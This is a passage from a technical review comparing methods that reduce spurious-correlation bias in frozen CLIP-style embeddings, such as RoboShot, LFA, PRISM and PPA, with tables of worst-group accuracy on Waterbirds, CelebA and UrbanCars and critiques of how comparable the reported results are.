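| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 58.0 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

Other groups have published 11 comparisons on Waterbirds, including Ye and colleagues' tests of ALIGN and AltCLIP and one test by Mertia and colleagues. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy in eight of them and lowered average accuracy in eight. In both tests of ResNet-50, which the developers had not tried, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy. No other group reproduced the developers' gain of 26.5 points.

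Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also list RoboShot as a baseline, but they apparently copied its CLIP scores from Lu and colleagues, since the scores match to the second decimal except in one row. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they give RoboShot a worst-group accuracy of 69.60% and an average of 96.05%, which don't match the listed gap of 42.45 points. The original scores of 26.61% and 69.06% do. The error makes RoboShot appear to excel on the model where it fails. Their ALIGN and AltCLIP baselines come from Adila and colleagues, so none of these results are new evidence about RoboShot.

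#### Why the numbers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline accuracy of the unedited model. For ViT-B/32, Lu and colleagues report almost the same worst-group accuracy after RoboShot as its developers do, but their zero-shot baseline is 13.5 points higher, which halves the gain. They used the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". Wu and Cai (2025) used essentially the same prompts in *SegDebias* and got a similar baseline, 41.5% on the worst group and 69.1% on average. The developers' baseline was 27.9% on the worst group and 80.7% on average, and the wording of the class prompts probably explains most of the difference.

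For ViT-L/14, the zero-shot score on the worst group ranges from 27.6% in Ye and colleagues' paper to 45.3% in Wu and Cai's. This difference of almost 18 points is larger than most reported gains from RoboShot. Prompts, image preprocessing and the choice of released weights may all contribute to it, so comparing a RoboShot score from one paper with a zero-shot score from another is unreliable.

Ye and colleagues measured a RoboShot score of only 39.3% for ViT-B/32, compared with the developers' 54.4%. Their baseline nearly matches the developers', so the difference here must come from the edit itself. The most likely cause is a different list of phrases from the language model, since single phrases had a large effect in the ablations.

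The same paper also includes a test of template selection that serves as a useful control. Ye and colleagues picked one of 80 standard prompt templates at random in each of three runs and did not edit the embeddings. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on Waterbirds was 40.1% for the worst group and 87.8% overall, compared with 41.5% and 71.4% for RoboShot. A random template therefore improved worst-group accuracy almost as much as RoboShot did, without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, RoboShot was clearly better, with 79.5% on the worst group against 74.9% for a random template.

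### Other datasets

The results on CelebA are the most consistent. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy there for all three models that Lu and colleagues tested, by 1.6 to 9.3 points, and for four of the five that Ye and colleagues tested. Average accuracy usually rose too. In Ye and colleagues' tests, worst-group accuracy also rose by a mean of 2.5 points on PACS and 7.1 on VLCS, with little change in average accuracy. Across their four datasets and five models, RoboShot improved worst-group accuracy in 16 of 20 cases.

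Zaazou and Thomas built another test by pasting people from everyday photographs into stereotyped scenes, such as women in kitchens and men on construction sites, and asking for the person's gender. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to 52.5% with CLIP and from 64.2% to 67.0% with SigLIP 2. Average accuracy rose by about two points with both models. The gains in their tests were small but came without the usual losses, perhaps because someone who knew the cue wrote the phrases.

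Of the research groups, Lu and colleagues chose datasets that differed most from the developers'. They used the developers' phrases for datasets that had published ones, and generated phrases for the other datasets with a tool like ChatGPT.

| Dataset | Average, zero-shot | Average, RoboShot | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 70.21 | 59.84 | 42.21 | 53.30 |
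| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 61.81 | 53.10 | 44.83 | 32.75 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 26.02 | 19.79 | 18.06 | 10.88 |

In the skin-lesion data, the coloured patches that appear next to benign lesions are a well-known spurious cue. RoboShot raised the worst-group score there by 11 points but lowered the average by 10. On the X-ray data and FMoW, it lowered both scores. The X-ray scores are consistent with a worst group of only 58 images, so the drop in that group would be about seven images. FMoW has 62 classes and five groups of regions, so it is very different from a dataset with one cue that takes two values.

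Lu and colleagues blame the method as well as the phrases. They argue that projection flattens the distribution of the embeddings, while TIE preserves it by shifting every image by a fixed amount. Their results support this to a degree, because TIE and RoboShot both depend on text directions and TIE does better on all three datasets. But full TIE uses a label for each image's spurious attribute. TIE*, which guesses those labels, is the fairer comparison, and it also beats RoboShot on all three datasets.

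### Can anyone name the cue in advance?

*PRISM* explicitly assumes, as RoboShot and LFA do implicitly, that biases in a model's images also appear in its text, so text is enough to find them. Lu and colleagues object that language models make things up. Mertia and colleagues' objection about cues specific to one dataset is more basic, because it applies even to a language model that never makes things up.

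Adila and colleagues had answered part of this before either paper appeared. They argued that RoboShot still works with weaker language models, which their own results only partly support, and they attributed the ALIGN failure to the text encoder. Both answers concern how well a language model describes cues that are common knowledge, so neither addresses the UrbanCars problem.

An alternative is to look for the cue in the images. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this without class labels, in three steps:

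1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes from each caption.
2. The vision-language model under study ranks the images by their similarity to a query, such as "person".
3. For each object or attribute, the method compares its frequency among the top-ranked images with its frequency in the whole collection.

A difference that stays away from zero under repeated resampling counts as an association. The captions contain mistakes, but these matter less than one might expect. Suppose captions mention an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't. Then

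observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

so the direction of the association is right whenever α is larger than β. This assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates in the top-ranked images as in the rest. A captioner that shares the ranking model's biases might not.

Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television photographs grey and ranked the whole set by the word "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey, and their method identified "black-and-white" as the strongest association. After they projected that direction out of the query's embedding, grey images appeared at about their normal rate. RoboShot makes the same kind of edit, which worked here once the right cue had been identified from the data.

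The associations also vary between models. When AIMv2 was used to search a collection of faces for "person", smiling people were 12.3 percentage points more common among the top results than overall. With a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, they were 8.7 points less common. The CLIP result reversed on a second collection of faces, although 14 of the 15 associations that Parent and colleagues could check there kept their direction. A language model that sees only the class names would miss such differences because it gives the same answer for every model and collection.

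Parent and colleagues call these associations "unanticipated", but they did not ask people or language models to predict them. Their closest test compared SPELUNKA with an older method, Distill, which picks phrases from a list written by a language model. They measured how well each method's features predict which images the model ranks in the top 5%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 16 features, SPELUNKA scored 0.93 on jewellery and 0.97 on photographs of people, against 0.80 and 0.88 for Distill. With only two features, Distill did slightly better on jewellery, 0.63 to 0.56. These scores measure how strongly a feature is associated with the query, but a strong association is not necessarily misleading, since "bracelet" should be associated with "jewellery".

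A person still has to decide which associations are spurious. For an LFA user, that may be easier than guessing them from scratch, and the user could search the unlabelled images that LFA trains on. On UrbanCars, captions would presumably mention the cows and fire hydrants that a language model would be unlikely to list. Nobody has yet tried building RoboShot's directions this way.

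## Other linear maps trained on frozen embeddings

LFA classifies only 55.2% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, and it isn't obvious which of its restrictions is to blame: the frozen model, the linear map or the lack of training labels. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, reached 83.5% with the same frozen model, CLIP ViT-B/32, and a linear classifier. A matrix can reproduce any two-class classifier of this kind. If w is the difference between the classifier's two weight vectors and δ = c¹ − c⁰ is the difference between the class vectors, then

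Π = δwᵀ / ‖δ‖²

gives ⟨Πx, δ⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩, so zero-shot classification with Πx makes the same predictions. A much better matrix than LFA's therefore exists for this model. The difficulty is finding it without knowing the groups.

Zhu and colleagues used class labels for every training image. Other methods use invented sentences, or a few labels from the setting where the classifier will be deployed. Unlike LFA, all of these methods train on a loss with a lower bound.

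### Sentences instead of images

PRISM needs no images. Given the class names, a language model lists likely misleading cues and writes scene descriptions with slots for the class and the cue. Filling the slots in every combination puts landbirds over water as often as it does waterbirds, so the descriptions lack the correlation between class and cue that makes biased photographs hard to learn from.

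Let t(a, y) be the text embedding of a description with cue a and class y, after multiplication by a matrix P and rescaling to length one. The loss has two parts:

L = mean of [1 − ⟨t(a, y), t(a′, y)⟩] + mean of max(0, ⟨t(a, y), t(a, y′)⟩ − m)

The first mean covers pairs with the same class and different cues, which training draws together. The second covers pairs with the same cue and different classes, which training pushes apart until their similarity falls to the margin m. Neither part can be negative. The printed formula leaves out P and the rescaling, but P is the only thing training changes, and without rescaling the loss would keep falling as P grew. In *PRISM*, a margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

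PRISM then multiplies both the image and the class vectors by P. Since ⟨Px, Pc⟩ = ⟨PᵀPx, c⟩, PᵀP corresponds to LFA's Π, apart from any rescaling of the class vectors. This matrix can shrink or stretch an embedding along a set of perpendicular directions but can't reverse any of them, whereas LFA's training can produce a Π that does.

The paper doesn't state how P is initialized. Random initialization would do less damage here than in LFA, because a random matrix roughly preserves inner products when it multiplies both vectors. The errors in those products would still be around 0.04 in 768 dimensions, which is as large as many of the gaps between similar classes. Training lasts one epoch, with learning rates of 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.01 for CelebA, so it can change the matrix far more than LFA's published settings allow.

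With CLIP ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and fell by 0.7 points on CelebA. These gains are large for a method that trains without images, but they may be hard to reproduce. Mertia and colleagues measured only 67.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using a higher-resolution version of the model. The results also depend heavily on which language model writes the descriptions. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o, but 68.3% with DeepSeek-R1 and 58.9% with Llama 3.2, both below the 72.8% of unmodified CLIP.

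PRISM depends on text showing the same biases as images. Its developers tested this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds instead of photographs. For one minority group, accuracy was similar on descriptions (41.9%) and photographs (38.3%). For the other, it was 33.1% on descriptions but 87.6% on photographs. CLIP therefore has one weakness on both text and images and another mostly on text, and training on text targets both.

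### Inferring groups from a biased classifier

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA) starts by making a classifier worse on purpose. Let the rows of Z be the class vectors. PPA multiplies each image embedding by

N = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

Chuang and colleagues used this formula to remove spurious prompts, but here it removes the class names. The resulting embeddings lack much of the direct evidence about the bird, so a linear classifier trained on them with the true class labels relies more on the background. The images it misclassifies are probably those whose background conflicts with their class.

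PPA then uses the biased classifier's mistakes in place of group annotations. It splits each class into the images the classifier got right and those it got wrong, which gives four inferred groups for Waterbirds. With CLIP ResNet-50, the split caught 80.4% of the worst group in the training set, or 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its precision was 44.3%, so it must have flagged about 100 images in all. Splitting by zero-shot mistakes instead caught only 46.4% of the same group, with a precision of 15.6%.

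Next, PPA trains a linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the inferred group. If h_g is the score for group g and β_g is that group's share of the training set, the loss for an image in group g is

−ln [exp(h_g + τ ln β_g) / Σ exp(h_g′ + τ ln β_g′)]

where the sum runs over all groups g′ and τ is a setting close to 1 (unrelated to the τ of LFA's training). The added term ln β_g gives common groups a head start during training. With the true Waterbirds counts, landbirds on land begin 4.1 points ahead of waterbirds on land, so the classifier must learn a higher score for the rare group to overcome the handicap. At test time PPA drops the added term, and the classifier then behaves roughly as if all groups were equally common. Finally, PPA adds up the weight vectors of the groups within each class, leaving one vector per class.

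Zhu and colleagues present a proof that this rule minimises the average error over equally weighted groups, but the proof has a gap because it treats a ratio as proportional to its logarithm. For each class, the optimal rule adds up the ratios P(g | x) / P(g) of that class's groups, whereas PPA adds up the logarithms of those ratios. The two rules agree when an image's evidence about the class is independent of its evidence about the cue, because each ratio is then the product of a class factor and a cue factor. This is roughly true of Waterbirds, whose images are composites, so the gap may matter little there.

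The ablation below separates the two main ideas. It gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Class names removed, no frequency correction | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Frequency correction, class names kept | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Frequency correction with true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The frequency correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, removing the class names adds 21 points. On both datasets, using inferred groups instead of known ones lowers the score by less than three points.

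PPA starts from CLIP's text vectors, so it begins as a zero-shot classifier. Its cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, and weight decay discourages large weights. PPA still needs group annotations on the validation images, because Zhu and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy. BAR has no validation set, so they used the last epoch for it. After adding 5% of BAR's test images to the training set, they reached 91.5% with ViT-L/14, compared with 81.7% for zero-shot classification.

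The results also suggest that a linear map is enough. Replacing PPA's linear layer with a two-layer network slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, from 84.3% to 83.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 90.4% on CelebA. Better supervision helps far more than a more flexible map on these benchmarks.

### Pushing confusable pairs apart

Mertia and colleagues look for pairs of training images that come from different classes but have unusually similar CLIP embeddings, so they don't need to name the cue or infer groups. If an urban car and a country car form such a pair, the likely reason is a shared background or second object.

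On UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 cross-class pairs above the chosen similarity threshold share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million cross-class pairs. Nearly half of the pairs above the threshold (47.6%) share both shortcuts, compared with 0.9% of all cross-class pairs. The 18.1% matches the rate expected from the dataset's construction. Each shortcut agrees with the class 95% of the time, so a cross-class pair shares a given shortcut with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and at least one of the two with probability 1 − 0.905² = 0.181.

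The method selects these pairs once, from the unedited embeddings, along with a similar number of same-class pairs whose similarity falls below a second threshold. It then trains a matrix W. With z = Wx / ‖Wx‖ and s_ij = ⟨z_i, z_j⟩, the two losses are

L_push = mean over selected cross-class pairs of max(0, s_ij − m_push)

L_pull = mean over selected same-class pairs of max(0, m_pull − s_ij)

and training minimises their sum. These are hinge losses: a pair contributes to the gradient until its similarity reaches the margin, and then stops. The push margin lies below the threshold that selected the cross-class pairs, and the pull margin lies above the one for same-class pairs, so every selected pair has some distance to move.

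Rescaling to length one keeps both terms within fixed limits even without the hinges. The hinges add a stopping point for each pair.

#### Scores on UrbanCars

The pair-based map reached 81.18% on the worst joint group of UrbanCars, compared with 38.71% for a linear head on the unedited embeddings and 61.29% for SEM, the best competing method. The map classified about 12 more of the group's 62 images correctly than SEM did, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

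Mertia and colleagues report the same average accuracy, 81.18%, under two classification rules, the prompt rule and a linear head trained afterwards. The linear head's figure is more reliable. It varied by 0.93 points between seeds, and a separate run in the supplement scored 83.87%. Under the prompt rule, accuracy varied by 2.28 points between seeds, and the supplement's run scored 66.13%, far outside that range.

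The instability may arise because the loss doesn't measure whether the edited image embeddings still align with the class prompts, which W does not edit. Rotating all the edited image embeddings together leaves every s_ij unchanged. W starts as the identity matrix, which preserves CLIP's alignment between images and text, but training can then weaken that alignment. This can hurt classification with fixed prompts, though a linear head adjusts to the change. PRISM avoids the problem because it applies P to both the images and the prompts.

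The evidence for the margins is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole. The ablation gives accuracy on the worst joint group with a linear head:

| Terms in the loss | With margins | Without margins |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 48.39 | 58.06 |
| Pull only | 6.45 | 61.29 |
| Both | 83.87 | 79.03 |

Removing the margins from the full loss lowers the score by 4.84 points, which is three images out of 62. When the loss has only one term, removing the margins helps. But in the table, the two terms work much better together than apart, with or without margins.

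#### What the class labels contribute

This method needs a class label for every training image and at least some images that break the correlation. On BFFHQ, its worst-group accuracy with a linear head rose from 84.0% to 95.9% as the share of such images grew from 0.5% to 5%. It doesn't need a text encoder, so Mertia and colleagues could also test it on DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. There the score rose only from 80.65% to 83.87%, a difference of two images, because the unedited embeddings were already good. With SigLIP it rose from 62.90% to 87.10%.

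Replacing the class labels in LFA with CLIP's own predictions would probably fail on the images that matter. CLIP tends to classify a landbird over water as a waterbird, so LFA would put it in the same class as a real waterbird over water and wouldn't push the two apart. On UrbanCars, where zero-shot classification is right only half the time, the predicted classes would be almost useless. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) also needs true class labels, although it trains no map. It identifies spurious directions from a frozen classifier's mistakes and suppresses them.

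### Keeping several directions for a new setting

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) inspired LFA's trained matrix but has a different aim. It assumes a large labelled source dataset, which may contain a misleading correlation, and a handful of labelled images from the target setting where the classifier will be used. It extracts several features that predict the class in the source data, then uses the target labels to choose among them, without trying to decide in advance which features are spurious.

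The projection step learns directions Π₁, …, Π_d. Each one minimises the classification loss on the source data, subject to being perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

Π_i = argmin of E[loss(⟨Π_i, x⟩, y)], with Π_i ⊥ Π_j for all j < i

On Waterbirds, the early directions are closer to a classifier that uses the background than to one that uses the bird. The constraint forces later directions to rely on other evidence, such as the bird. Without the constraint, every direction would be a solution to the same convex problem, so they would all be nearly identical. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the unconstrained version often learned only shortcut features and failed on the more severe shifts.

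Their code enforces the constraint with a QR decomposition after every gradient step, while RoboShot does this once for its text directions. The code also multiplies each column of Q by the matching diagonal entry of R, which restores the length and sign it had after the earlier directions were subtracted. This is useful because a near-duplicate direction stays short, whereas RoboShot stretches it to length one. The directions start from small random weights. The starting point should matter less than in LFA, because training uses labels and the loss for the first direction has no false minima.

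The probing step trains a linear classifier on the d projected features, using M labelled target images. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far this classifier's error can exceed that of the best linear classifier on all the features. Leaving out constants and a term that doesn't depend on d, it is

‖w* − Q_d w*‖ + √(d / M)

Here w* is the best target classifier and Q_d projects onto the d directions kept. The left-hand term is the part of w* that the projection discards, and it shrinks as d grows. The right-hand term is the error from estimating d weights from M labelled examples. With M = 100, it is about 2.3 for d = 512 and 0.2 for d = 4. Keeping a few directions is therefore best when the target resembles the source, and keeping more is worth the added estimation error when it doesn't. Consistent with this, one direction was enough in the experiments for Waterbirds images that follow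 the usual correlation, while images that break it needed more directions and more labels.

With one label per class, the method reached 91.2% accuracy on Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose test images show different subspecies from the training images. A standard linear probe reached 87.1%. With five labels per class, the method reached 99.2% and the probe 98.8%. On satellite images from Africa (FMoW), the method beat the probe by 2.7 percentage points with one label per class and 2.1 with five.

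These label counts exclude the labels used for tuning. Chen and colleagues chose among 54 combinations of learning rate, regularisation and d using a separate labelled validation set from the target setting. A user with only 100 labels would have to split them between probing and tuning. They also report average accuracy on each target set rather than worst-group accuracy, so their results can't be ranked against LFA's. The approach suits someone who has many labelled but biased images.

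### Two nonlinear methods and an untrained one

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) replaces the matrix with nonlinear functions of the image and text embeddings. It measures statistical dependence with kernels, which can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. The objective rewards dependence between the new representations and the class, penalises dependence on the named cue, and rewards agreement between image and text. With one encoder fixed, the best version of the other solves an eigenvalue problem, so training alternates between two closed-form steps. The normalisation in that problem keeps the solution finite. Where labels are missing, CLIP's zero-shot predictions supply starting values for both the class and the cue. FairerCLIP updates the class predictions after each round but keeps the cue predictions fixed, because the cue becomes harder to predict as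 the debiasing succeeds. The paper assumes true cue labels in the validation set, so the version without training labels still uses group information.

Zhang and Ré developed contrastive adapters, which are small two-layer networks trained on frozen embeddings with a contrastive loss. Ordinary training of such a network can reach only 36.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group with CLIP ResNet-50. Contrastive training pulls an image that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies towards images of the same class that CLIP classifies correctly, and pushes it away from its nearest neighbours in other classes. A cross-entropy term keeps the adapted embeddings close to the text vector of their class. This method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 90.0% and reached 83.7% on Waterbirds. With only 100 labelled training images from Waterbirds, one of them from the smallest group, it beat zero-shot classification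 by 20.8 points. This gain is far larger than what LFA's training adds to RoboShot, though Zhang and Ré also had group annotations for validation.

Whitening is closer to LFA in that it computes its map from unlabelled embeddings. It subtracts the mean, rotates the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. LFA's loss depends on the unlabelled images only through their mean, whereas whitening discards the mean and uses the variation around it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help. A regularised linear probe relies more on directions with large variance, because it can use them with small weights, and the background of an image may well vary more than the bird. Whitening removes that advantage by giving every direction the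 same variance.

Under Holstege and colleagues' theory, if a simulated cue is five times as large as the true feature and agrees with the class in 90% of the training data, the limiting weights after whitening give the cue about 2% as much influence on the score as the true feature. Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, especially when there are about as many images as dimensions, so they estimate the variances with a shrinkage method that limits this. They need no group annotations, even for validation, but they need class labels to train the probe.

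### Comparing the reported scores

The table puts the trained methods side by side. Scores are worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Data and labels | Loss | Starting point | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA | Unlabelled images, named cues, labels for validation | Alignment with spurious directions minus alignment with useful ones | RoboShot's edit | Waterbirds 55.2, CelebA 83.4 (ViT-B/32) |
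| *PRISM* | Sentences from a language model, no images | Pull together same class, push apart same cue, with a margin | Not stated | Waterbirds 84.2, CelebA 84.0 (ViT-L/14) |
| PPA, Zhu and colleagues | Class labels, groups for validation | Cross-entropy on inferred groups, corrected for frequency | Class text vectors | Waterbirds 83.5 (ViT-B/32); Waterbirds 87.2, CelebA 90.4 (ViT-L/14) |
| Pair-based map, Mertia and colleagues | Class labels, a validation split | Hinge losses on selected pairs | Identity matrix | UrbanCars 81.18, Waterbirds 81.95 (ViT-L/14, prompt rule) |
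| Project and Probe, Chen and colleagues | Labelled source images, a few target labels, target validation labels | Classification loss with perpendicular directions | Small random weights | Average accuracy only |
| FairerCLIP, Dehdashtian and colleagues | Images, named cue, true or predicted labels, cue labels for validation | Kernel measures of dependence | Zero-shot predictions if labels are missing | Waterbirds 78.1, CelebA 86.1 (ViT-L/14) |
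| Contrastive adapters, Zhang and Ré | Class labels, groups for validation | Contrastive loss plus cross-entropy | New two-layer network | Waterbirds 80.7 (ViT-B/32); Waterbirds 86.9, CelebA 84.6 (ViT-L/14) |

Most of these scores come from different protocols. The FairerCLIP figures are those listed in *PRISM*, and the pair-based map used the higher-resolution ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Even without editing, zero-shot classification with ViT-L/14 scores 27.0% on the worst CelebA group in Zhu and colleagues' paper, 62.1% in Zhang and Ré's and 72.8% in *PRISM*, presumably because the prompts differ. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, and differences in gains over zero-shot classification are even weaker evidence.

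The fairest comparison is between PPA and contrastive adapters, which use the same kinds of labels and report the same zero-shot baseline for ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds. In that setting, PPA scores 2.8 points higher than contrastive adapters, and LFA trails both by more than 25 points. LFA's gap is too large for prompts or seeds to explain, and the most likely reason is that LFA does not use class labels on the training images. On CelebA, LFA with the smaller ViT-B/32 comes within about a point of PRISM and contrastive adapters with ViT-L/14, so how much LFA loses without class labels depends heavily on the task.
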